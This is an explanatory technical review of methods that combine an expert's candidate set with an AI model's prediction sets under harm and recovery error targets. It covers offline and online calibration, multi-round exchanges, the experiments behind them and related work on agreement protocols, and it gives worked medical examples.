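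Whether this trust is calibrated depends on how the designer chose ε and δ. One doctor's list might contain the true label in 90% of cases and another's in 50%. If the model's scores for the true label are distributed the same way for both doctors when their lists contain it, and the same way for both when their lists miss it, then the same ε and δ give both doctors the same cut-offs. This is because neither target depends on how often a doctor's list contains the true label.

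The designer can make the cut-offs reflect a doctor's reliability by comparing pairs of ε and δ that give the same overall coverage and keeping the pair with the smallest sets. If the doctor names diagnoses at random, this search should lead to roughly equal cut-offs. The search needs data separate from the final calibration cases.

The theorem's proof assumes that the scores are the true probabilities and that the doctor's list depends only on the case x that the model sees. Under those assumptions, one cut-off for all labels gives the shortest sets for any overall coverage, so the doctor's list can't shorten them further. It can shorten them only if the doctor has information the model lacks, or if the model's scores are wrong. Both are common, but the theorem doesn't show that two cut-offs are the best way to use what the doctor knows. Two cut-offs give every label on the list the same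 advantage, whether the doctor is nearly certain of it or added it as an afterthought.

### Calibrating on past lists

In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, so the designer uses the model's scores and computes the cut-offs from past cases. For each case, the records must include the true label and the list the doctor wrote before seeing any advice. The researchers call their method Collaborative Uncertainty Prediction (CUP), and its offline version works as follows:

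1. Divide the calibration cases into those where the doctor's list contained the true label and those where it did not.
2. Compute the score of the true label in each case.
3. In the first group, which has n₁ cases, set b to the score in position ⌈(n₁ + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the smallest.
4. In the second group, which has n₂ cases, set a to the score in position ⌈(n₂ + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.

If a doctor's lists are right in 80% of 500 cases, the two groups contain 400 and 100 cases. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.30, the cut-offs are the 381st smallest score in the first group and the 71st smallest in the second.

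For a new patient, nobody knows which group the case belongs to, but this doesn't matter. The system can see whether each candidate label is on the doctor's list, and applies the matching cut-off. Within each group, the rank argument from ordinary conformal prediction holds as long as the new case and the doctor's list are exchangeable with the old ones. Harm is then at most ε and recovery at least 1 − δ. If there are no ties, harm is also above ε − 1/(n₁ + 1) and recovery is below 1 − δ + 1/(n₂ + 1). (The appendix swaps the names of the two cut-offs in its proof, so an engineer should follow the main text.)

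Recovery is harder to calibrate for good doctors because they have fewer misses to calibrate on. With 100 misses and a target of 70%, realized recovery typically deviates from its average by about 4.5 percentage points. A doctor who is right 95% of the time has only 25 misses in 500 cases, which raises the typical deviation to 8.5 points. Pooling several doctors' records gives more data, but the targets then hold on average across the doctors, not for each one.

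The two targets determine overall coverage. If h is the coverage of the human set, then the combined set contains the true label in a share

h(1 − ε) + (1 − h)(1 − δ)

of cases, when both targets are met exactly. For h = 0.80, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.30, this is 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90. The system loses 4 truths per 100 patients and recovers 14.

The same settings would be a bad choice for a stronger doctor. At h = 0.98, the system removes the correct answer from the doctor's list for 4.9 of every 100 patients and adds a correct answer the doctor missed for 1.4. With these settings, the combined set contains the correct answer less often than the doctor's own list whenever h exceeds 0.933. A designer needs a stricter limit on harm for experts this good, unless shorter lists are worth the loss.

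### People change their lists

The offline guarantee assumes that doctors keep writing the same kind of list, but their lists will probably change once they have worked with the system for a while. The researchers call this change human-to-AI adaptation. For example, doctors may write shorter lists for patients they have learned the model handles well, or longer lists because the system will remove the weak candidates.

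A trial with doctors offers weak evidence that this happens. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. One group worked alone. The other listed up to three diagnoses, then saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise the list. The correct diagnosis was on 37.2% of the lists from the group without AI, but on only 25.4% of the first lists from the group with AI. Doctors may put less effort into a first list if they expect a second chance. But the researchers did not test this difference, and the group with AI was less experienced, with a median of 10 years against 15.

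The online version of CUP handles changes by adjusting a cut-off after each case, once the true label is known. If the doctor's list contained the truth, only b changes:

b_new = b + η(1 − ε) if the system removed the true label

b_new = b − ηε if the system kept it

If the doctor's set omits the true label, the system updates a in the same way, with δ in place of ε. The step size is η. With η = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, removing a true label raises b by 0.019, so a probability cut-off of 0.05 falls to 0.031. Each time the system keeps a true label from the doctor's set, the cut-off rises by 0.001. Nineteen such cases offset one removal, so the cut-off stays steady when the system removes the true label in one of every 20 cases where the doctor's set included it.

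This works without any assumption about how doctors behave. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so if b rises above 1, the system can't remove any named label and b starts to fall. If b drops below 0, every true label is lost and b rises again. Because b can't drift away, its upward and downward steps must nearly cancel, which requires the share of harmful removals to approach ε. The researchers prove that after N₁ cases in which the doctor had the truth, this share differs from ε by at most

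(1 + η × max(ε, 1 − ε)) / (ηN₁)

With the settings above, the limit is 5.1 percentage points after 1,000 such cases. Raising η to 0.1 lowers the limit to 1.1 points, but one harmful removal then reduces the probability cut-off by 0.095, which can noticeably lengthen the next patient's list.

Like other methods that adjust after each outcome, this one needs prompt test results. It also doesn't guarantee overall coverage. If doctors become careless and h falls from 0.80 to 0.60, coverage can drop from 90% to 85% even though both targets are still met exactly. Whoever deploys the method therefore has to monitor the doctors' own lists as well as the combined sets.

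### Experiments with constructed experts

The researchers tested CUP on photographs, diagnoses and crime rates. In each test, they compared the combined sets with the human sets, and with ordinary conformal sets from the same model at about the same coverage. The photographs came from ImageNet-16H, the collection of distorted images in 16 categories that Straitouri and colleagues also used, and the model was an image classifier called VGG19. For diagnosis, they used DDXPlus, a collection of artificial patient records, with GPT-4o and GPT-5 as the models. Each entry below gives coverage and the average number of labels:

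| Task and model | Human set | Combined set | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, highest distortion | 72%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.36 | 88%, 1.48 |
| | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
| Photographs, second-lowest distortion | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.43 | 98%, 2.27 |
| | 96%, 2.00 | 98%, 1.77 | 98%, 2.10 |
| Diagnoses, GPT-4o | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |
| | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |
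| Diagnoses, GPT-5 | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
| | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |

The "δ" column in the paper's tables for these two tasks is mislabeled and actually lists the recovery targets, 1 − δ. In the first row for photographs, ε is 0.05 and the "δ" column gives 0.70. If 0.70 is the recovery target, the formula gives 0.7245 × 0.95 + 0.2755 × 0.70 = 0.88, which matches the reported coverage of 0.8823. If δ were 0.70, coverage would be 0.77. The table for crime rates has the correct heading.

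Combined sets had higher coverage than the human sets in every row and fewer labels than the model's own sets. They were also shorter than the two-label human sets for photographs and, when the model was GPT-5, the two-diagnosis lists. Some differences are small, and one is unreliable. For two-label human sets at the second-lowest distortion, the combined sets averaged 0.33 fewer labels, but their average length had a standard deviation of 0.44 across ten random divisions of the data.

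The human sets helped most when the model was weak. Adding a two-diagnosis list shrank GPT-4o's sets from 9.12 labels to 3.14 and GPT-5's from 1.95 to 1.65. An appendix attributes the GPT-5 results to GPT-5-mini, so it isn't clear which model produced them. The smaller gain for the stronger model fits the theory, since a better model leaves fewer errors for the human set to correct. Current models might gain even less, unless the person has information that the model lacks.

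Crime rates are numbers, so the sets here are ranges. The model predicts a range for each community, and a value's score is its distance outside that range. Values inside the range get negative scores. The researchers trained two versions of this range, one for values inside the person's interval and one for values outside it. With a weaker simulated expert, whose intervals had 76.0% coverage and an average width of 0.581, the combined sets had 86.2% coverage and a width of 0.380. The model alone had a width of 0.394 at the same coverage. With a stronger expert, the combined sets had a width of 0.528, compared with 0.608 for the model alone, both at 94.8% coverage.

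To test the online version, the researchers changed the data partway through or sorted them, for instance from younger to older patients. The online version kept harm and recovery close to their targets, while fixed cut-offs let them drift away. To imitate people adapting to the AI, the researchers switched the human sets for photographs from two labels to three. This tests whether the cut-offs can follow a change, but nobody in the experiment was learning from the AI. The comparison also put the fixed cut-offs at a disadvantage, because the researchers had tuned them on one-label sets.

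### What real experts might change

The researchers constructed these human sets instead of having experts write them. For photographs, they pooled several people's answers and took the one or two most common labels. For diagnoses, they took the top entries from a list that a rule-based program had generated along with the artificial patient. For crime rates, they added random noise to the true answer.

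Pooling several people's answers makes the "person" look much more accurate than one individual. In the tests by De Toni and colleagues, individuals were right for 60.3% of the most distorted photographs, whereas the most common answer was right for 72%. The same effect appears for doctors in a larger dataset. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, collected 40,762 lists of diagnoses that physicians had written for 2,133 cases, and compared them with lists from five language models from 2023 and early 2024. A single physician's list missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, compared with 22% for combined lists from five physicians.

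Pooling physicians' answers also tends to leave the model only the hardest cases to recover, and these are hard for the model too. Depending on the model, its list contained the correct diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases that a single physician missed, but in only 17% to 32% of those that five physicians all missed. Experiments with pooled answers therefore overstate how good one person's list is and probably understate how much a model can add to it.

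The crime data also favours the method because the person is simulated by adding noise to the truth. The simulated person's errors are unrelated to the model's, which is ideal for combining the two. Real people's errors overlap more with the model's, although Zöller and colleagues found that physicians and language models overlapped less in their errors than the models did with one another.

The experiments measured whether the combined set contained the correct answer, but nobody used the set to make a decision. The trial by Bentegeac and colleagues shows that people can see the correct answer and still not choose it. When the doctors' first list was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they added the correct diagnosis in only 85 of 178 cases. When their first list contained the correct diagnosis and GPT-5's suggestion was wrong, they dropped the correct diagnosis in only one of 69 cases. A program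 that joined the two lists would have included the correct diagnosis in all of these cases, though the lists would have been longer. The doctors would still have had to recognize the correct diagnosis in the joined list, which they failed to do in 93 cases when GPT-5 showed it to them.

### Asking an expert for a set

A doctor asked for "plausible" diagnoses has to decide how likely a diagnosis must be to count. One doctor may list everything above 1%, and another only what seems more likely than not. If they share calibration data, the same two cut-offs on the model's scores apply to very different lists.

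People could be asked to list every answer they consider possible, but it is hard to design a payment that rewards them for doing so. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) proves that no payment rule can make it strictly best for people to list exactly those answers. Listing an impossible answer has to lower their payment, or people will pad their lists. But with any such penalty, people will leave out possible answers that are too unlikely to justify the risk.

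A threshold avoids this problem. The designer picks a number σ below 0.5, charges σ for every listed answer and pays 1 if the list contains the truth. Adding an answer with probability p changes the expected payment by p − σ, so a person who wants the highest payment lists every answer above σ and no others. This is the same trade between length and coverage that produces the two cut-offs. Suppose σ is 0.15, and the doctor believes that patient 2 has skin cancer with a probability of 0.60, ringworm 0.25, eczema 0.10 and psoriasis 0.05:

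| List | Chance it contains the truth | Charge | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| skin cancer | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| skin cancer, ringworm | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| skin cancer, ringworm, eczema | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Shah and colleagues did not test this rule, but they tested a related one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It cut a worker's bonus by a fixed percentage for each wrong answer listed, and cancelled it if the list left out the correct answer. In three experiments, each with over 200 workers, people named languages, animals or textures. Workers used the option to give a set, listing two or three answers in more than 40% of responses. Their lists also differed significantly from those of workers who got a fixed bonus. The experiments didn't check whether the lists matched what workers believed, and a clinic is unlikely to pay doctors based on their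 lists. It could still ask doctors for "every diagnosis with more than about one chance in seven" and show them their score under the payment rule once test results arrive.

Fixing the length of the list is simpler. In their later study of repeated exchanges, Noorani and colleagues had people guess the number of shapes in an image by giving a range of exactly three whole numbers. A fixed length makes people's lists comparable, but a doctor who is certain has to add filler answers, and one who is unsure has to drop real candidates.

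A set also leaves out which of its labels the person finds more likely. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), people labelling images gave probabilities for their answers. These probabilities made better training labels for an image model than the two most likely labels alone, weighted equally. That result concerns training rather than advice, but it suggests that people's rough probabilities contain usable information that a list of labels leaves out. A clinic with enough records could ask doctors to mark their first choice and calibrate a third cut-off for it.

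The system also has to match the doctor's words to the model's labels. A menu of diagnoses makes this easy, but it may remind doctors of diseases they would not have thought of. If a menu is used, the calibration lists must come from the same menu. With free text, synonyms and typing errors are common. Zöller and colleagues matched 84% of physicians' answers to a standard medical vocabulary by comparing words, and used a language model to find the closest entry for the rest. A wrong match would count as a miss by the doctor or add a disease the doctor never named.

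## Exchanging sets over several rounds of conversation

CUP returns a combined set once, and the doctor can't reply. For patient 2, CUP removed ringworm from the doctor's list, and the doctor couldn't mention that the patient's child has ringworm. In their 2026 paper on multi-round collaboration, Noorani and colleagues let the exchange continue until the person decides to stop.

### How a conversation runs

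In each round, the person sends a set of possible labels and can add a message. The system passes the whole conversation to the model, computes a new score for every label, and returns its own set, also with a message. The person then revises their set, asks for more information or stops. After the conversation, somebody establishes the true label, and the system adjusts its cut-offs before the next case.

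This example returns to patient 2 and uses the earlier cut-offs, a probability of at least 0.05 for a label the doctor has named and at least 0.40 for any other label. After seeing the first set, the doctor types that the patient's child has ringworm. Suppose this makes ringworm ten times as likely relative to the other diagnoses, as before, and that the model's new probabilities reflect this correctly.

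| | Eczema | Psoriasis | Skin cancer | Ringworm | Doctor's list | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.04 | skin cancer, ringworm | eczema, skin cancer |
| Round 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.29 | skin cancer, ringworm | skin cancer, ringworm |

In the second round, eczema falls short of 0.40 and ringworm easily reaches 0.05. The doctor stops there, and a skin scraping confirms ringworm.

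The researchers have the two parties exchange sets so that each can judge how far to trust the other's input. Both can revise that judgment over several rounds.

### When did the person have the answer?

With a single round, harm means that the doctor's list contained the true label and the combined set does not. With several rounds, the doctor's list can change, so someone has to decide which versions count. Noorani and colleagues leave this to the user, who writes two rules. The harm rule specifies the rounds in which the system must keep the true label because the doctor already had it, and the recovery rule specifies those in which the system must supply the true label because the doctor lacked it.

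A clinic could write the harm rule in several ways. Suppose the true diagnosis is ringworm, and the doctor names it in the first list, drops it from the second and restores it in the third. Three possible rules would treat these rounds differently:

| The doctor had the answer if | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the latest list contains it | yes | no | yes |
| any list so far contains it | yes | yes | yes |
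| at least two lists so far contain it | no | no | yes |

The first rule stops protecting a diagnosis once the doctor drops it, even if the doctor dropped it because the system left it out. The second rule continues to protect it. The third doesn't protect diagnoses the doctor considers only briefly, which keeps the sets shorter, but it also provides no protection in the first round, when a doctor may be easiest to sway.

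The experiments used the first rule. If the system omits the true label in even one round where the rule applies, the case counts as a harm error. The conversation about ringworm is therefore a harm error, although the second set corrected the first and the doctor ended with the right diagnosis. The experiments measured recovery only in the last round. A recovery error occurs if neither the person's latest set nor the system's set contains the true label at that point.

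The true label and the final round are unknown during the conversation, so the system checks, for every label, whether a rule could apply in the current round if that label were the true one.

### From rules to cut-offs

The system has two thresholds, τ for harm and λ for recovery. In round r, it returns

C_r = {y : s(T_r, y) ≤ τ × A_harm(y, r) + λ × A_rec(y, r)}

Here T_r is the conversation so far, and s is the nonconformity score, which in the experiments was 1 minus the model's probability. A_harm is 1 if the harm rule could apply to label y in this round and 0 otherwise, and A_rec is defined the same way for the recovery rule.

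Under the rules used in the experiments, labels in the person's latest set get the cut-off τ and all others get λ, so each round works like the single-round method. Under other rules, both cut-offs can apply to the same label. For example, if the harm rule covers any diagnosis the doctor has ever named, one the doctor named and then dropped gets the cut-off τ + λ, which makes it easier to include than either rule alone would.

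Both thresholds stay fixed during a conversation, while the scores change as the model receives more text. This approach assumes that a score means roughly the same thing in the first round as in the third, which is doubtful if the model becomes more confident simply because the conversation is longer. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring a language model's calibration separately at each turn. A designer could use that measurement to find rounds with poor scores, which can make the sets larger than necessary but don't invalidate the error guarantee.

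The updates resemble those in the online version of CUP, except that both thresholds change after every case:

τ_new = max(0, τ + η(E_harm − ε))

λ_new = max(0, λ + η(E_rec − δ))

E_harm is 1 if the case contained a harm error and 0 otherwise, and E_rec is defined the same way for recovery errors. The targets are ε for harm and δ for recovery, and η is the step size. Suppose τ is 0.60 and both η and ε are 0.05. After a case with a harm error, τ rises to 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.6475. After a case without one, it falls to 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5975. The minimum probability required for a named label, 1 − τ, therefore drops from 0.40 to 0.3525 after a harm error and rises to 0.4025 otherwise.

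The single-round method in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* limits harm as a share of the cases in which the person's list included the correct answer, while the multi-round method limits it as a share of all cases. With ε = 5%, the multi-round system can make harm errors in up to 5 of every 100 cases. If a doctor's list includes the correct answer in 80 of those 100 cases, these errors can affect one in sixteen of the doctor's correct lists. If it does so in only 20, they can affect one in four.

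The recovery target δ has no effect when it is higher than the rate at which the doctor's last list misses the correct diagnosis. If the list misses it in 20 of 100 cases, there can be at most 20 recovery errors, so a target of δ = 30% is met even if the system never adds a diagnosis, and λ falls to zero. To recover the correct diagnosis in 70% of this doctor's misses, the designer would have to set δ to 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%.

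### A guarantee that starts out weak

Noorani and colleagues prove that after T cases

share of cases with a harm error ≤ ε + (1 + η)/(ηT)

and that the same bound holds for recovery errors with δ in place of ε. The theorem assumes that both thresholds start at zero.

The proof resembles the one for CUP's online version. No harm error can occur while τ is 1 or more, so τ never exceeds 1 + η. Over T cases, τ rises by at least η times the excess of harm errors over εT. That excess is therefore at most (1 + η)/η, and dividing by T gives the bound.

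With η = 0.05, that excess is at most 21 errors:

| Cases so far | Upper limit on harm errors, with ε = 5% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2% |

After 100 patients, the guarantee permits 26 harm errors where the designer wanted 5. Much of this weakness comes from starting τ and λ at zero. At those values, only a label with a probability of 1 can enter the set, so the first doctors to use the system would mostly see empty sets. Raising τ from zero to 0.60 would take 13 harm errors.

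If τ starts at 1, the same proof gives a much lower limit of ε + 1/T, or 6% after 100 cases. In the early cases, the system would keep everything the doctor had named, which lengthens the set only slightly when the doctor's lists are short. Starting λ at 1 would be less practical, because the system would add every diagnosis the doctor had left out.

As with CUP's online version, the limit holds however the person behaves. But it applies to the system's sets, not the doctor's final answers, so the researchers needed experiments to find out whether fewer errors in the sets lead to better answers.

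### A simulated consultation

The first experiment used artificial patient records from DDXPlus. GPT-4o-mini played the physician and received the patient's age, sex and first symptoms. DeepSeek-Chat played the AI assistant and received other clinical evidence, but not the age or sex. The simulated physician always kept exactly two diagnoses, which it could revise after each reply. It chose when to stop, up to a limit of six rounds.

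Error rates settled near their targets. The simulated physician more often abandoned a correct first answer when the researchers raised the target for harm errors, and more often found a diagnosis it had missed when they lowered the target for recovery errors.

The simulated physician's instructions made this result likely. They included "DO NOT stubbornly repeat your previous answer" and explained that unexpected suggestions probably rested on evidence the physician couldn't see. A simulated physician with these instructions will tend to follow the sets, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much a real physician would follow them.

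The two sides may also have shared more information than the researchers intended. The assistant's prompt template, printed in the appendix, includes the physician's information on the line after a statement that the assistant can't see it. If the experiment used this template unchanged, the assistant had the patient's age and sex.

### Counting shapes with an assistant

The second experiment involved 50 people recruited online. Each completed 20 trials, for a total of 1,000 interactions. In every trial, they had to work out how many triangles, squares or stars a crowded image contained:

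1. The person saw the image for one second and guessed a range of exactly three whole numbers, such as 14 to 16.
2. A Gemini model, which received a copy of the image with heavy noise, gave a probability for each count. The system turned these into a prediction set.
3. The person looked at the image again for half a second, then saw the set and revised the range.
4. The model received the conversation so far, and the system returned a second set.
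5. The person gave a final range and then saw the true count.

The researchers assigned each person to one of three settings:

| Setting | Target for harm errors | Target for recovery errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

Everyone in a setting shared one pair of thresholds, which carried over from one person to the next, so only one person could take part at a time. Sharing them tested whether the method worked for people of different skill, and error rates settled near the targets. The task was hard, so the recovery targets are less lax than they look. A recovery error can occur only when the person's latest range misses the count, so if the rates cover all trials, as in the theorem, a rate of 50% means that at least half of those ranges were wrong.

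The researchers first compared trials with and without a system error. In setting A, people whose first range contained the true count abandoned it in 5.1% of trials without a harm error and 35.3% of trials with one. In setting B, people whose first range missed the true count found it in 35.8% of trials when the system's set contained it and 6.4% when the set did not.

People abandoned correct answers more often in setting B than in setting A, which had the stricter harm target. They recovered from wrong first answers more often in A than in setting C, which had the laxer recovery target. The discussion of these comparisons doesn't include the size of the differences, confidence intervals or significance tests.

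We can roughly estimate the uncertainty in the 35.3% figure for Setting A, which had about 17 people and 340 trials. At the target rate of 5%, about 17 of those trials contained a harm error, and 6 out of 17 is 35.3%. If those are the actual counts, the 95% confidence interval is 17% to 59%. It would probably be wider if it accounted for several trials coming from the same person. The rate is still very likely above 5.1%, but we don't know by how much.

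### Did the system's errors change people's minds?

Noorani and colleagues conclude that a harm error can directly cause people to discard a correct answer. That is plausible, but the first comparison can't establish it, because the system probably makes more errors on difficult images, where people are also less sure of their answers.

An extreme case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose people ignore the system and start with the right count in 100 trials, 80 with easy images and 20 with hard ones. On a second look, they abandon the right count in 2 of the easy trials and 7 of the hard ones. If the system makes harm errors on all the hard images and none of the easy ones, people abandon the right count in 35% of trials with an error and 2.5% of trials without one. This gap is as large as the one in setting A, even though the system had no influence.

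The recovery figures have another problem. A trial counts as a recovery error only if the person's second range still misses the count, which excludes trials where people found the count themselves on the second look. If the researchers counted those trials as having no error, the gap between 35.8% and 6.4% is partly a product of the definition.

Comparing the settings gives better evidence that the targets affect people's answers. It avoids most of these problems because the researchers, not the difficulty of the images, determined who used which setting. If the system caused the whole 30-point gap in setting A, raising the harm rate from 5% to 30% would lead people to abandon about 7 or 8 more correct answers per 100 trials. But each setting had only about 17 people, so a few stubborn or suggestible participants could noticeably change the result. A larger trial could compute the sets that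 A and B would each produce for the same image and conversation, then choose at random which set to show.

The results also don't include the length of the system's sets. A designer can always reduce both kinds of error by making the sets longer. To choose between settings A and B, we would need to know how much longer the sets in A were and whether people found them harder to use.

The claim about trust remains untested. The researchers didn't ask participants how much they trusted the system, and they didn't report whether people followed correct sets more often than incorrect ones, or short sets more often than long ones. They could make both comparisons with the records they already have.

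Fixing the length of people's ranges stopped them from raising their accuracy simply by giving longer ones. But it also meant that people couldn't show how uncertain they were through the length of their ranges, as the system could with its sets. The experiment therefore tests at most half of the claim that sets help both parties judge each other.

### The truth after every case

Like the online version of CUP, this method can't adjust its thresholds until the true label is known. The T in the bound counts only cases with known labels, so the bound tightens more slowly when labels arrive late.

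A clinic that can't confirm every diagnosis could confirm a random sample of them and update the thresholds only after those cases. If it tested one patient in ten, it would need 10,000 patients to reach the limit of 7.1%. The sample has to be random for the same reason as in a coverage audit.

*Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* describes a 2026 method by Kiyani and others for a related problem, deciding when to call for support. The method limits how often the system misses useful support while keeping calls low. The system doesn't observe every outcome, so it makes some choices at random to learn from them. Applying this idea to exchanged sets would require a new guarantee.

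### Talking until both sides agree

Researchers had earlier studied how two parties can reach agreement by exchanging beliefs. In 1976, Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same correct prior probabilities and update them perfectly by Bayes' rule. He proved that their current probabilities for an event must be equal if each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. This holds even if they have seen different evidence. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such people can reach agreement by taking turns stating their probabilities, as long as the number of possible states of the world is finite.

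Real doctors and models don't update their estimates perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect reasoning with a weaker condition called conversation calibration. For example, a model might estimate a 21% chance of skin cancer. The doctor, who knows that the patch has changed shape, answers 44%, and the model moves to 38%. If the agreed tolerance is 10 percentage points, the conversation ends there, because the two estimates are only 6 points apart.

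The doctor meets the condition if each stated probability is right on average, given the model's previous one. For example, in the cases where the doctor answers 40% after the model gives 20%, the share of patients who have skin cancer must be 40%. The model must meet the same condition in its own rounds.

Suppose a doctor and a model take turns stating a probability, and each new probability is right on average given both that number and the other's last one. Then they come within a tolerance t of each other in all but a share q of cases after at most 1/(t²q) rounds, because disagreement improves accuracy. In cases where the doctor's new probability differs from the model's by more than t, the doctor's average squared error is lower than the model's by at least t². As long as more than a share q of cases remain that far apart, each round lowers the average squared error over all cases by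 at least t²q. This error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(t²q) such rounds.

For agreement to within 10 points in 90% of cases, the limit is 1,000 rounds. Most conversations should end much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. If the two parties exchange a probability for each of four diagnoses, the limit rises to 4,000.

Collina and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't require numbers. Each party names the action it rates best, such as home care or referral, and they stop when each rates the other's choice nearly as high as its own. The limit is 1/(tq) rounds, where t is measured on a scale of usefulness from 0 to 1. For the same values of t and q, this is 100 rounds, regardless of the number of diagnoses. The model needs information about how the doctor values each outcome.

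Noorani and colleagues argue that people have to provide less under their method, which requires only a set, than under agreement protocols, which require probabilities or expected values. This argument is weaker against the version of those protocols in which people name actions, since naming a treatment is at least as easy for a doctor as listing diagnoses. The two approaches differ more importantly in their assumptions about the person.

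An algorithm can enforce conversation calibration for any model, but nobody can enforce it for the doctor. A designer can only check past records to see whether the doctor meets it, and that takes a lot of data when people state probabilities. Even if both parties round to the nearest 10%, each round has 121 possible pairs of numbers. If each party instead names one of two actions, there are only four pairs. If doctors aren't conversation-calibrated, the theorem guarantees neither agreement nor better accuracy.

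Noorani and colleagues assume nothing about the person, but their guarantee is weaker than that of agreement protocols. If a doctor ignored the system completely, the sets would still meet both targets, but the doctor's decisions would be no better than before. Agreement protocols guarantee a final prediction at least as accurate as either party's first one, provided that both parties are calibrated.

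The doctor and the model can also agree too early. Suppose the doctor observes one symptom and the model has data on another. Each symptom occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other, and the disease is present exactly when a patient has both symptoms or neither. Alone, each would put the chance of disease at 50%, so they agree immediately and stop, although their combined information would settle the diagnosis. Exchanging sets has the same weakness, because both would list "disease" and "no disease". The problem would be solved if either could tell the other whether its symptom was present, which is a good reason to allow messages alongside sets.

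### What to send, and how people respond

Exchanging more text does not always help, at least between language models. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different halves of a maze and had them take turns choosing the next move. When the copies passed each other their full responses, including the reasoning, both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it received the whole map.

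Sending a probability for each move worked better than sending only the preferred move, but only when the probabilities were calibrated. For three of the four models tested, sending the probabilities the model wrote worked no better than sending a single move. The researchers trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each message, based on that message and the previous one. After four rounds, the corrected probabilities at least doubled the success rate of the uncorrected ones. With GPT-5.4-nano, however, a crude rule that replaced unlikely moves such as "up" and "left" did about as well, so much of that model's improvement had little to do with small differences in uncertainty.

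In any system that recomputes its scores during a conversation, the model's probabilities may drift toward the previous speaker's view regardless of the evidence. Shi and colleagues' analysis identifies this risk, although they did not test people or prediction sets. If the doctor names ringworm and the model's probability for ringworm rises only because the doctor named it, the doctor's opinion counts twice, once in the score and again in the choice of cut-off. The update rule would still keep the error rates near their targets, but the doctor might mistake the returned set for independent confirmation. A designer could check for this drift by giving the model the same case with different doctors' lists and comparing the scores.

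The maze experiment also suggests a way to relax the assumption about people in agreement protocols. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance of skin cancer and a doctor answers 40%. If only 30% of patients in such cases have skin cancer, a program could pass 30% on to the model instead. This would correct the doctor's messages, but not what the doctor concludes from the model's replies.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) addresses that second problem by predicting how people will respond. It models both the true answer and how the displayed information changes the person's final answer, so a designer can choose what to display by its expected effect on the decision. In the counting task, such a system could estimate how often people abandon a correct range when the set omits it, and weight that omission accordingly. This approach aims directly at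 better final answers, which the method of Noorani and colleagues influences only through its sets. But it requires data on how people respond to each kind of display, and those responses may change as people get used to the system.
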